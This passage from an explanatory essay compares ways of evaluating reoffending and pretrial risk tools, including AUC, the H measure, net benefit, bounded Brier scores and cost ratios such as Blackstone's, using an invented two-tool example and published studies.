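| B, low | 6.6 | 0.132 | 0.608 | 0.1053 | 0.0640 |
| B, medium | 4.8 | 0.172 | 0.29 | 0.1131 | 0.0328 |
| B, high | 0.46 | 0.686 | 0.102 | 0.0627 | 0.0064 |

The average loss is 0.0968 for A and 0.1032 for B. The formula gives the same figures, 0.32 × 0.3025 and 0.32 × 0.3225.

A's lower average loss is consistent with its higher AUC, but the two averages cover different cost ratios. More than half the weight in A's average is at k = 9.6, which B's average does not include, and a tenth of the weight in B's is at k = 0.46, which A's does not include. Hand calls it incoherent to weight the cost ratios differently for each tool. How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on what happens to victims and defendants, so it cannot change when an agency buys a different tool. He likens the practice to measuring one person's height in inches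 and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

The charge has practical force here, as one can see by trying each tool at the other's cost ratios.

| | At A's cost ratios and weights | At B's cost ratios and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss with A | 0.0968 | 0.0864 |
| Average loss with B | 0.0864 | 0.1032 |

A comparison of A and B at either one's cost ratios would be fair, but B does better at A's ratios and A does better at B's. The AUC instead compares 0.0968 with 0.1032, which come from different columns.

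No other fixed set of cost ratios would reproduce the AUC for every tool. Suppose a court tossed a coin for each person to decide whether to use A or B, then flagged the people whose band had a rearrest rate above the threshold probability. At any cost ratio, the court's expected loss would be halfway between its loss with A and its loss with B, so it could never be lower than the loss with the better tool. But ranking all 1,000 people by the rearrest rate of the band they ended up in gives an AUC of about 0.709, higher than A's 0.6975 or B's 0.6775. An average of the lowest losses over cost ratios fixed in advance could not rate the coin toss above both tools.

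The weighted average of c is 0.20 for both tools, because the average of calibrated probabilities is always the base rate. A threshold probability of 0.20 corresponds to k = 4, the exchange rate for a single cutoff at this base rate. The tools differ in how widely their cost ratios spread around that point. The spread is wider for a tool that separates people more sharply.

Hand also objects that, for tools with bands or other coarse scores, the weights fall on a few isolated cost ratios. Hardly anyone believes that k is either 1.33, 2.67 or 9.6 and nothing in between. In a three-band tool, two of the values are also of little interest. When k is 9.6, flagging everybody is as good as the best use of tool A, and when k is 1.33, flagging nobody is as good. Two thirds of the weight in A's average is therefore at cost ratios where the tool is of no use to the court. Hand proposes the H measure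 instead, which uses the same cost weights for every tool.

### Cutoffs that ignore the costs

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but not his premise that users find the best cutoff, which they consider far too optimistic. Some users don't know about ROC curves, and a cutoff that was best in the validation data may not be best for the next group of people. They also point out that nobody disputes the AUC as a measure of ranking, since the chance that one random person outscores another doesn't depend on the costs of errors. Hand objects to using the AUC to evaluate decisions.

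In their alternative, somebody picks a person at random from the scored group and uses that person's score as the cutoff, whatever the costs are. The costs vary independently, with all values of c between 0 and 1 equally likely. On the scale used here, which is half of theirs, the expected loss is

π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²] / 4

The second term depends only on the base rate, so the tool with the higher AUC always has the lower expected loss. Because the costs and the way of drawing the cutoff are the same for every tool, the objection that AUC is incoherent no longer applies. If a random half of the chosen person's band is flagged along with everyone above it, the expected losses for the invented tools are 0.2184 for A and 0.2216 for B.

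The common statement is most literally true under this procedure. Per 1,000 people, A produces on average 368.4 false positives and 68.4 misses, while B produces 371.6 and 71.6, so A has 3.2 fewer of each. The reductions are equal because a cutoff at a random person's score flags half the group on average, whatever the tool. When the number of flags is the same, each flag that a better ranking removes from someone who will not be rearrested goes to someone who will, so false positives and misses fall by the same number.

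Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later showed that the costs need not be spread evenly. If the cutoffs are random, the expected loss falls linearly as the AUC rises for any distribution of costs, including a single known value of k. A therefore has the lower expected loss at every cost ratio if a court draws its cutoffs at random, but B is better when k is between about 0.46 and 3.6 if the court chooses them well. This theorem is more general than the 2011 version, but it assumes that the court does not use what it knows about costs.

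It is hard to find a court or prison service that picks its cutoff at random. The Federal Bureau of Prisons applies the same cutoff of 40 points to every man on PATTERN's general scale, and localities that use the Public Safety Assessment write down a matrix in advance. These choices may be bad, but they are not random. At a base rate of 20%, random cutoffs would give even a tool that ranked everybody perfectly an expected loss of 0.17, because most of them flag far too many people. A court that ignored the tool and flagged nobody would have a lower expected loss, 0.10, over the same range of costs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves say that such a complete absence of information will hardly ever occur.

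A more charitable reading is that the randomness represents the developer's ignorance of the cutoffs agencies will use. Agencies typically set their cutoffs only after they have picked a tool, so a developer who sells to many counties can't know them in advance, and averaging over the possible cutoffs is reasonable. But this particular average is doubtful because it treats flagging 2%, 50% and 98% of defendants as equally likely, which a developer with any knowledge of pretrial release would not expect. The even spread of costs is questionable for the same reason, since it gives half the weight to cost ratios below 1, at which a miss is less serious than a false alarm.

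Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also prove a version in which the agency does respond to costs, by flagging a share of people equal to the cost of a miss on the scale from 0 to 1, which is k/(1 + k). If all values of c are equally likely, the expected loss is again a linear function of the AUC. This rule is better than drawing lots, but in the invented example a court that followed it would still flag too many people. At k = 4 it would flag 80% of them, although police rearrest only 20% and the best use of tool A flags 47%. At k = 1 it would flag half, although flagging nobody has a lower loss than any use of tool A.

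In their own data, which model did better depended on the rule for deciding whom to flag. They tested two common prediction models, a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.791 and a decision tree with an AUC of 0.671. When the share of people flagged was set according to the costs, the naive Bayes model had the lower expected loss, 0.188 compared with 0.248. When both models used a fixed cutoff at a predicted probability of 0.5, the decision tree had the lower expected loss, 0.375 compared with 0.510. The naive Bayes model presumably ranked people well but gave inaccurate probabilities. An agency that used those probabilities without correcting them would have done worse by choosing the model with the higher AUC.

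### When the number of places is fixed

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) reply that the incoherence does not depend on costs. An agency that cares only about the share of correct decisions, but does not yet know its threshold probability, might average that share over the thresholds it could end up using. The AUC is a linear function of such an average only if the thresholds come from the tool's own scores. The agency would then have to believe that it was likely to use a threshold of 90% with one tool and unlikely to use it with another. They find this irrational, because the decision about a person should depend on how likely the event is, not on the method that produced the estimate.

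The dispute arises because a cutoff can be either a probability or a share of the population. If it is a probability, someone with a 25% chance of rearrest should get the same treatment under every calibrated tool. If it is a share, the treatment also depends on everyone else's scores, so a 25% chance may be enough for a flag with one tool but not with another. Flach and colleagues draw cutoffs at random from the scores of the people assessed, which amounts to drawing a share at random. Hand and Anagnostopoulos agree that this is coherent when something outside the tool limits the number of flags. Their examples are medical screening and fraud detection, where staff can investigate only so many cases. Intensive supervision with a limited number of places is similar.

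Even then, they think the AUC is a poor measure, because it treats all shares as equally likely. An agency with few places knows that it will not supervise almost everybody. If it knows the number of places, it can count the errors at that number instead of averaging over shares. They conclude that the AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate, depending on how the user sets the cutoff.

The two sides agree about the mathematics. Hand shows that the AUC cannot represent the average loss of agencies that set their cutoffs according to their costs, if all of them face the same range of costs. Flach and colleagues show that it can represent the average loss when the share of people flagged is random, which refutes any claim that the AUC is meaningless as a measure of decisions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues complain that many people in machine learning had read Hand's papers as making that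 claim. Hand and Anagnostopoulos have the stronger argument on the question that matters to a court, because a coherent average can still be taken over situations that the court will never face.

The case of a fixed number of places is unusual in that an agency can compare tools without any cost ratio. Suppose there are K places and P people who will have the event, and the tool gives places to T of them. There are then K − T false positives and P − T misses, and the loss is

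(K − T) + k × (P − T) = K + kP − (1 + k) × T

The tool with the largest T has the lowest loss, whatever the value of k. When the number of places is known, Flores and colleagues therefore recommend comparing tools by the share of places that go to people with the event, or by the share of people with the event who get a place. Both measures rank tools in the same order.

If the invented court has 100 supervision places and fills them at random from each tool's high band, A's list contains about 43 people whom police would otherwise rearrest and B's contains about 69. B finds more of these people when there are fewer than 305 places, and A finds more when there are between 305 and 1,000. Averaged over every possible number of places, A finds 65.8% of the people with a new arrest and B finds 64.2%. A's average is higher only because of its results above 305 places, which are irrelevant to a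 programme with 100. An agency that expected between 50 and 200 places would also have no reason to choose A.

Which tool is better depends on the programme. Virginia's plan also fixed the share in advance, but at the low end of the scale, diverting the lowest-risk 25% of prison-bound nonviolent offenders. If the invented court diverted the 250 people with the lowest scores, breaking ties at random, about 24 of them would be arrested again with tool A and 33 with tool B, so A is clearly better for this purpose.

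The costs of the two errors still matter when the number of places is fixed, because choosing 100 places instead of 400 trades false positives against misses just as choosing a cutoff does. Most decisions about pretrial release do not involve filling a fixed number of places. A judge can release one defendant without having to detain another, so the relevant cutoff is a probability that depends on k. A county with a full jail comes closer to having a fixed number of places, since each new detention may force a release. Even then, the county knows roughly how many beds it has and can compare how many dangerous people each tool would put in them.

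## Measures that take the costs of errors into account

A court that decides each case separately needs the cost ratio k to compare tools, and the right measure depends on how much the court knows about k. The court may have settled on one value or only on a range. A developer that sells the same tool to many counties may have to allow for almost any value.

### One known cost ratio

If the court knows k, expected loss already ranks the tools correctly. Medical researchers more often report the same information as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006:

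net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people scored and t is the threshold probability. The odds t/(1 − t) equal 1/k, so when k = 4, four false positives cancel one true positive.

In the invented example, the threshold probability at k = 4 is 0.2, and the court flags A's high and medium bands but only B's high band.

A: 0.150 − 0.320 × 0.25 = 0.070

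B: 0.070 − 0.032 × 0.25 = 0.062

The unit is one true positive per person scored. A is as useful as a tool that correctly flagged 70 people in every 1,000 and made no false positives. Its lead of 0.008 is worth 8 extra true positives per 1,000 people, or 32 fewer false positives, which is the gap between the two losses of 520 and 552. The two measures always agree at a single cost ratio, because with π as the base rate

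net benefit = π − loss/(k × n)

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It also shows a line for flagging nobody, which stays at zero, and a line for flagging everybody, which starts at the base rate and falls to zero where the threshold probability equals the base rate. A tool is worth using only at threshold probabilities where its curve is above both lines.

| Threshold probability | k | Flag everybody | Tool A | Tool B |
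|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| 0.15 | 5.7 | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.072 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| 0.25 | 3 | −0.067 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | −0.143 | 0.026 | 0.056 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.600 | 0 | 0.038 |

At a threshold of 0.1, tool B adds nothing because even its low band has a rearrest rate of 13%, so the court would flag everybody. At 0.5, tool A adds nothing, as the comparison of losses at k = 1 showed. The curves cross at 0.217, where k is 3.6.

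*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) argues that the graph would confuse fewer people if its axes were labelled "benefit" and "preference". It recommends a tool if it has the highest benefit across the range of preferences that people might reasonably hold. By that rule, a court should choose A if its members hold values of k between 4 and 9, and B if they hold values between 1 and 3. If reasonable values ran from 1 to 9, neither tool would qualify.

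The formula counts what happens to flagged people, which can seem odd for a programme such as Virginia's, where the tool is used to select low-risk people for diversion from prison. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, therefore distinguish the net benefit for the treated from the net benefit for the untreated. The second counts true negatives and subtracts k for each miss. At k = 4, it is 0.280 for A and 0.248 for B. The gap of 0.032 is four times the earlier one because the unit is now a true negative, but A still ranks above B.

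Other measures that use a single cutoff don't have this property. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, combines the positive predictive value and the true positive rate with equal weight. For the flags that suit k = 4, it is 0.448 for A and 0.464 for B, so B scores higher despite its higher loss. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found the same problem in a cancer example. F1 was highest for a test that missed more cancers, although a missed cancer can be fatal and a false positive led only to a biopsy.

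Decision curves are now routine in medicine. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 results for the term in the medical database PubMed for 2022 and notes that the TRIPOD guidelines for reporting prediction models recommend the method.

### A range of cost ratios

Officials who can't agree on one value of k may still agree that it lies between 3 and 9. The threshold probability is then between 0.10 and 0.25, and a natural measure is the tool's average loss over that range. The costs are again c for a false positive and 1 − c for a miss, so c is also the threshold probability. Flores and colleagues show how to calculate this average without calculating the loss at each threshold.

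Take someone who has the event and to whom the tool gives a probability s. The court misses this person at every threshold above s, and each miss costs 1 − c. Adding up those costs from s to the top of the range, b, gives [(1 − s)² − (1 − b)²]/2. Someone without the event is a false positive at every threshold below s, at a cost of c each time, and adding up from the bottom of the range, a, gives (s² − a²)/2. Both expressions are differences between squared errors, divided by two. The average loss over all people and all thresholds between a and b is therefore

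[mean of (y − s′)² − mean of (y − y′)²] / [2 × (b − a)]

where y is 1 for people who have the event and 0 for the others. To get s′, one raises every probability below a to a and lowers every probability above b to b. The same step turns the outcomes y into y′. A predicted probability of 0.6 and one of 0.9 lead to the same decision at every threshold between 0.10 and 0.25, so the formula treats them alike. Flores and colleagues call this the bounded-threshold Brier score. Their main statement of it leaves out the 2, which appears in their proof, but the omission doesn't affect how tools rank.

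Tool A has the lower average loss for k between 3 and 9 (0.097, against 0.106 for B), and B has the lower average loss for k between 1 and 3 (0.093, against 0.116 for A). A court can therefore choose between these tools without an exact cost ratio if it knows whether most of its range lies above or below 3.6.

The bounded Brier score gives equal weight to all values of c in the range. A bounded version of the log loss, another common measure of predicted probabilities, spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of k instead. Values of k from 3 to 4.5 then get as much total weight as values from 6 to 9. With this weighting, the averages for k between 3 and 9 are 0.095 and 0.104. The choice of scale would matter more for a wide range, such as 1 to 100.

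Flores and colleagues tested the approach on predictions of breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but the recommended threshold has varied from 1.66% (k of about 59) to 3% (k of about 32). They compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a machine-learning model. One version of XGBoost was adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%.

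| Model | AUC | Full Brier score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, adjusted for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model has by far the worst full Brier score but the best bounded one, about 18% lower than the others. Its poor predictions at high thresholds matter little here, because no doctor would wait for a 50% risk of cancer before offering the drug. Choosing by AUC would have led to the second logistic model instead.

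Partial AUC, an older measure, is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually the part where the false positive rate is below some limit. For false positive rates up to 0.20, the average true positive rate is 0.26 for A and 0.37 for B. Such a limit doesn't account for the costs of the two kinds of error, so it can mislead a court that adopts it to avoid false alarms. At k = 4, A has a lower loss than B, but it achieves that loss at a false positive rate of 0.40, which is outside the limit, so the partial AUC would lead the court to choose B.

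The same stretch of the two ROC curves can also correspond to very different cost ratios. Between false positive rates of 0.04 and 0.10, tool A is part of the way through its high band, which is borderline at k = 1.33, while tool B is part of the way through its medium band, which is borderline at k = 4.8. Hand's objection that the full AUC weights cost ratios differently for each tool therefore applies to the partial AUC too. Flores and colleagues derive a variant that limits the threshold probability rather than the false positive rate, but the tool's own scores still determine the weights within those limits. They recommend the bounded Brier score instead.

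### No agreed cost ratio

If c ranges from 0 to 1, nothing has to be cut off and the formula becomes simpler. The average loss is then half the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes), provided that the court sets every cutoff according to its costs and all values of c are equally likely. Some papers equate the Brier score with the average loss, either because they omit the factor of two or because they have already doubled the costs.

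Tool A has a Brier score of 0.145 and tool B has one of 0.133. Lower is better, so B ranks first on this measure, although A has the higher AUC. A forecast that gave everybody the base rate of 20% would score 0.160. A's score is 9% lower than that, and B's is 17% lower.

B's better score doesn't settle which tool a court should use. An even spread of c puts half the weight on values of k below 1 and only a fifth on values above 4. B scores better overall because of its results for values of k between 0.46 and 3.6, which are irrelevant to a court that is sure k is at least 4.

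A cost curve shows which tool is better at each value of c, before any averaging. It plots expected loss against c, and each cutoff gives a straight line. Flagging A's high and medium bands gives a line that rises from 0.05 at c = 0, where only misses count, to 0.32 at c = 1, where only false positives count. Flagging B's high band gives a line that falls from 0.13 to 0.032. A tool's cost curve follows the lowest of its lines at each value of c, including the lines for flagging nobody and flagging everybody. An ROC curve contains the same information, but the reader has to calculate the losses. On a cost curve, the vertical gap between two tools is the difference in their expected losses.

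Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2013), in *ROC Curves in Cost Space*, compare the ordinary cost curve with a second curve, which shows the loss when the user flags everyone whose predicted probability is above c. If costs are doubled, as they are in the paper, the area under the second curve is the Brier score. The two curves coincide if the probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise the ordinary cost curve is lower, because it shows the loss at the best cutoff.

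Hand's H measure also averages the lowest loss at each cost ratio, using the same weights for every tool. H is the improvement on the better of flagging everybody and flagging nobody, scaled so that a useless tool scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Hand advised researchers to choose weights that reflect the problem, and to report a standard version as well so that others could compare results. His standard weights followed the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical over c and peaks at 0.5, where k is 1. With these weights, H is 0.083 for A and 0.184 for B.

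The peak at equal costs suits few problems in which the event is rare. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, report hearing from users with base rates of 2.4% and 0.032%. At equal costs, such users would lose very little by flagging nobody. The new default is Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), whose peak is at c = π. For a base rate of 20%, the peak is at k = 4. When the two groups are the same size, the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is flatter than the Beta(2, 2) that Hand and Anagnostopoulos report.

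Under the new default, H is 0.109 for A and 0.187 for B. B still scores higher because the weight distribution is very wide, with about a third of the weight on values of k below 1. The distribution's peak also depends on the base rate and not on any judgement about harm. Hand objected to fixing a cost ratio this way for the same reason. His objection is weaker here because the base rate sets the most likely cost ratio instead of the only one, but it still applies.

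Hand and Anagnostopoulos would rather have users supply their own best guess for the peak and a number for how sure they are of it. Flores and colleagues doubt that officials can give the second number, and prefer a lower and an upper limit, which people find easier to explain and defend.

### The dispute over the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, gave an example in which the Brier score seems to lead to a clearly bad choice of test. In the example, cancer has spread in 20% of patients. Missing the spread is very harmful, while the extra surgery that follows a positive test is fairly harmless. One test detects 95% of the cases but is positive for half the other patients. A second test detects only 50% of the cases and is positive for 5% of the others.

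| Test or policy | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.725 | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.725 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Treat everybody | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

These Brier scores treat a positive result as a prediction of 100% and a negative one as a prediction of 0%. If each result is treated instead as predicting the share of such patients who have the disease, the scores move closer together, to 0.139 and 0.117, but the specific test still has the better, lower score. Yet at a threshold of 5%, where k is 19, using the specific test is worse than operating on everybody. The two tests have the same AUC, but they are equally good only at k = 4, the exchange rate that the AUC of a single cutoff implies at this base rate.

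Flores and colleagues accept the example but attribute the problem to the range of costs, not the squared error. They argue that a surgeon who would operate at a risk between 5% and 20% should average the loss over those thresholds alone. The average loss is then 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one, so the sensitive test ranks better, as Assel and colleagues wanted. When Flores and colleagues ranked eight tests, models and policies by this bounded score, the order was almost the same as for net benefit at 5%. The exception was treating everybody, which does well at 5% and badly at 20%.

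Part of that reconstruction looks wrong. The model labelled as well calibrated has a Brier score of 0.17, and one that underestimates risk has a score of 0.15, although both rank patients in the same order. That shouldn't happen in a simulation of a million patients, because the Brier score is strictly proper, which means, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains, that its expected value is lowest only when the predictions are the true probabilities. In the original table, the calibrated model does score better, at 0.139 compared with 0.154. The figures for the two tests match the original, though, and the argument depends mainly on them.

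Assel and colleagues are therefore right that the full Brier score is a poor guide when one error is known to be much worse than the other. They did not test a version limited to realistic costs, so their evidence doesn't count against one. With a single agreed k, net benefit and expected loss rank tools identically, so the dispute disappears.

Net benefit and the Brier score still differ when people disagree about k, because net benefit gives every correct flag the same value at every threshold. Suppose everyone agrees how bad a new offence is, but not how bad it is to detain someone. A correct detention prevents the offence but still takes away a person's liberty, so it is worth less to those who think detention is worse. The Brier score allows for this, since a correct flag is better than a miss by 1 − c, which falls as the cost of detention rises. Flores and colleagues therefore prefer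 to average the loss across thresholds and use net benefit only for single thresholds. Their argument assumes that detention is equally costly whether or not the person would have offended.

### What bad calibration does to each measure

Suppose again that someone halves all of tool A's probabilities and the court goes on using them as if they were correct.

| Measure | A | A, halved | B |
|---|---|---|---|
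| AUC (higher is better) | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.678 |
| H measure, Beta(2,2) (higher is better) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.184 |
| Net benefit at 0.2 (higher is better) | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
| Average loss, k from 3 to 9 (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.106 |
| Full Brier score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.133 |

When A's probabilities are halved, a court using a threshold of 0.2 flags only A's high band and loses the benefit of flagging the medium one. As a result, A is no longer the better tool at k = 4 but the worse one. Its Brier score is hardly better than the 0.160 that comes from giving everybody the base rate. The AUC, the partial AUC, the H measure and the ordinary cost curve do not change, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

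The appropriate group of measures depends on how the court sets its cutoff. If judges act on the probability that the tool reports, halving the probabilities does harm, and the measures should reflect that harm. If the agency instead sets the cutoff from local rearrest rates at each score, the halving does no harm. The agency should then correct the probabilities before calculating net benefit or a Brier score. Otherwise, it may reject a good tool for a fault that is quick to fix.

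The direction of miscalibration matters too. Assel and colleagues took a model with an AUC of 0.75 and shifted its probabilities up or down. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit was 0.160 for the calibrated model, 0.158 for the one that overestimated risk and 0.148 for the one that underestimated it. The underestimating model had a better Brier score than the overestimating one, although underestimating risk is the more harmful mistake at k = 19. But the overestimating model's net benefit was only 0.0004 higher than that of treating everybody, so the model was close to useless at that threshold.

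Reporting the AUC and calibration separately doesn't solve the problem. *Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models for prostate cancer. One has the higher AUC, 0.67 compared with 0.61, but its probabilities are somewhat off. A doctor can't tell from those two facts whether the better ranking makes up for the worse probabilities, but can tell by comparing the models' net benefit at the threshold the doctor uses.

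### Net benefit of violence and reoffending tools

Researchers who validate reoffending tools often publish enough figures to calculate net benefit, even when they don't report it. The calculation needs only the base rate and the two error rates at a cutoff. The table gives the net benefit of three flags discussed earlier. The first two are medium or high scores on the men's scales of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, and the third is the high-risk flag for violence from COMPAS in Broward County.

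| Flag | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Net benefit at k = 1 | Net benefit at k = 4 | Values of k at which the flag is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN, men, general | 328 | 154 | 0.173 | 0.289 | 0.47 to 2.7 |
| PATTERN, men, violent | 145 | 308 | −0.163 | 0.068 | 2.1 to 11 |
| COMPAS, violent | 69 | 76 | −0.008 | 0.049 | 1.1 to 7.2 |

The last column gives the cost ratios at which the flag is better than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody. On PATTERN's general scale, that range ends at 2.7. At k = 4, flagging every man has a net benefit of 0.335, higher than the flag's 0.289, because nearly half of the men reoffend or return to custody. On the violent scale, anyone who considers a missed violent arrest no worse than a false alarm would do better to ignore the flag. These limits apply to the cutoffs, not the tools, because a different cutoff on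 the same scale would suit other cost ratios.

*Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* describes OxMIV, a tool for psychiatric patients that had a very high AUC of 0.89 when tested on new data. At a cutoff of 5%, it flagged 62% of those who committed a violent crime within a year and 6% of the others, and 11% of the flags were correct. These figures imply a base rate of about 1.2%, and about 7 true and 59 false positives per 1,000 patients. At k = 19, which matches the 5% cutoff, the net benefit is about 0.004, out of a possible 0.012. For anyone whose k is below about 8, using the tool at this cutoff is worse than flagging no one. About 8 false positives for each true positive may be acceptable if a flag leads to an extra appointment, but hardly if it leads to detention.

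When the event is common, a tool is useful only if its net benefit is higher than that of flagging everybody. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested a tool called OxRec on 1,770 people, of whom 43% reoffended within two years. They had chosen a threshold of 40% in advance, which corresponds to k = 1.5. At that threshold, flagging everybody has a net benefit of 0.05. The tool's AUC of 0.71 doesn't show whether its net benefit is higher than that.

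More recent work still discusses costs in words rather than numbers. In *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues (2025) used the records of 59,676 people in Sweden to develop OxMore, a tool that updates a person's estimated risk every month. They evaluated it by AUC, calibration and the Brier score, and reported error rates at several cutoffs. On new data, its AUC at the start of a sentence was 0.76 for both violent and general reoffending. They remark that policymakers usually have little tolerance for misses. They advise a higher cutoff where false positives are costly and a lower one where the aim is prevention, but do not say how far a probation service should move the cutoff.

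Yukhnenko and colleagues also compare OxMore's Brier score with that of a forecast that gives everybody a zero chance of reoffending. That forecast is easy to beat. If 30% of people reoffend, it scores 0.30, while giving everybody a 30% chance scores 0.21.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

The National Institute of Justice used the Brier score in a 2021 public contest to predict reoffending, described in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022). Contestants received data on more than 18,000 people released on parole in Georgia and predicted new arrests among another 7,807, in separate rounds for the first, second and third year. The entries with the lowest Brier scores won the accuracy prizes.

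For men in the first year, the best entry had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.210 for the best of several simple forecasts that used only averages by sex, race and age. Over all three years and both sexes, the winners' scores were between 9% and 18% lower than those of the best simple forecasts. By the third year, the scores for men had fallen to 0.146 for the winner and 0.162 for the simple forecasts. White and colleagues take the fall in the winning score to mean that the models became more accurate from year to year. But the simple forecasts' scores fell because fewer of the remaining people were arrested each year, and a rarer event lowers the Brier score of even the crudest forecast.

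A second set of prizes rewarded fairness between Black and white people. The score was

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − difference between the two groups' false positive rates)

To count false positives, the institute treated a predicted probability of 0.5 or more as a prediction of arrest. That cutoff is right only if k is 1, so the fairness prizes were based on the assumption that a miss and a false positive are equally bad, while the accuracy prizes were based on an average over every possible cost ratio. White and colleagues explain that the rules penalised false positives and not misses because wrongly labelling someone as high risk can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes, and because it uses up resources that others need. This is a reason to take false positives seriously, but it doesn't show that they are exactly as harmful as misses. Wheeler (2021),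 a contestant, objected in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that a cutoff of 0.5 makes no sense in practice.

The cutoff also made the fairness prizes easy to game. In the first year about 30% of people had a new arrest, so few predictions reached 0.5. The simple forecasts never did, so they flagged nobody, had no false positives in either group and received no penalty. *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge* (Mohler and Porter, 2021) tested several sophisticated ways of balancing the groups and found that none clearly beat simply lowering every prediction of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. This change removed the penalty and barely affected the Brier score.

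They used this trick in their own entry for women and came first, third and second in the three rounds. They say such a forecast is useless to a parole service, which needs to know who is at high risk. They also tried a cutoff of 0.3, close to the base rate, where the methods designed to balance the groups made more difference. A parole service with a k of 4 would need a cutoff of 0.2, and the contest's rules did not test fairness at that cutoff.

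## Where a cost ratio for criminal justice could come from

The k of 4 in the invented example is arbitrary, and a real parole service would need a reason for its choice. It could look to legal tradition, ask the public, measure how much harm each error does, or infer the ratio from a cutoff already in use. These methods give very different ratios, partly because they address different questions.

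### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". According to Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023), the US Supreme Court first invoked this principle in 1895 to justify the presumption of innocence. The Court invoked it again in 1970, when it held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases.

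If the maxim is a statement about costs, one false positive is as bad as ten misses. Then k is 0.1 and the threshold probability is 1/1.1, or 91%. A court that applied this threshold to risk scores would hardly ever flag anyone. In the invented example, police rearrest only 69% of the people in the riskiest group, tool B's high band. In the high band of PATTERN's general scale for men, 77.5% had a new arrest or returned to custody, which is also below the threshold.

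DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that the 91% doesn't follow from the maxim. Blackstone compared numbers of errors, whereas a threshold depends on how bad each error is. Juries that convicted only when they were 91% sure could produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well they told the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants were guilty.

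The invented tools behave in the same way. At k = 4 the threshold probability is 20% for both, but a court makes 320 false positives and 50 misses with tool A, and 32 false positives and 130 misses with tool B. The ratio of false positives to misses is more than six to one with A and about one to four with B. An agency that insisted on a fixed ratio of errors would have to change its threshold whenever it changed its tool, even if its view of the harms stayed the same. DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to want a particular ratio of errors at all. The Supreme Court has never committed itself to a ratio, though in Ballew v. Georgia (1978) it called a ten-to-one ratio of costs "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption".

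Few lawyers take the ten in the maxim literally. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* describes the maxim as a slogan for a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. Epps (2015) criticizes that preference in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, pointing out that it became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. Its modern defenders say that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. Epps objects that they look only at individual cases and overlook how the principle changes the whole system. On this view, the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and could even leave them worse off.

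Even someone who accepts the maxim for trials can't apply it directly to predictions. A trial concerns a past act, and a wrongful conviction punishes a person who didn't commit it. When a court predicts an arrest, the predicted act hasn't happened yet, so every flagged person is innocent of it. Unlike a wrongful acquittal, a miss always involves a new event and often a new victim.

The law treats detention before trial as regulation rather than punishment, and it does not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant will offend. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2022) describes a constitutional test under which the government may detain a defendant if its interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty. The doctrine does not specify how to compare the two. Blackstone's preference applies more strongly when a high score lengthens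 a sentence, as it could with Virginia's tool for sex offenders, because the extra time in prison is punishment.

### Asking the public and judges

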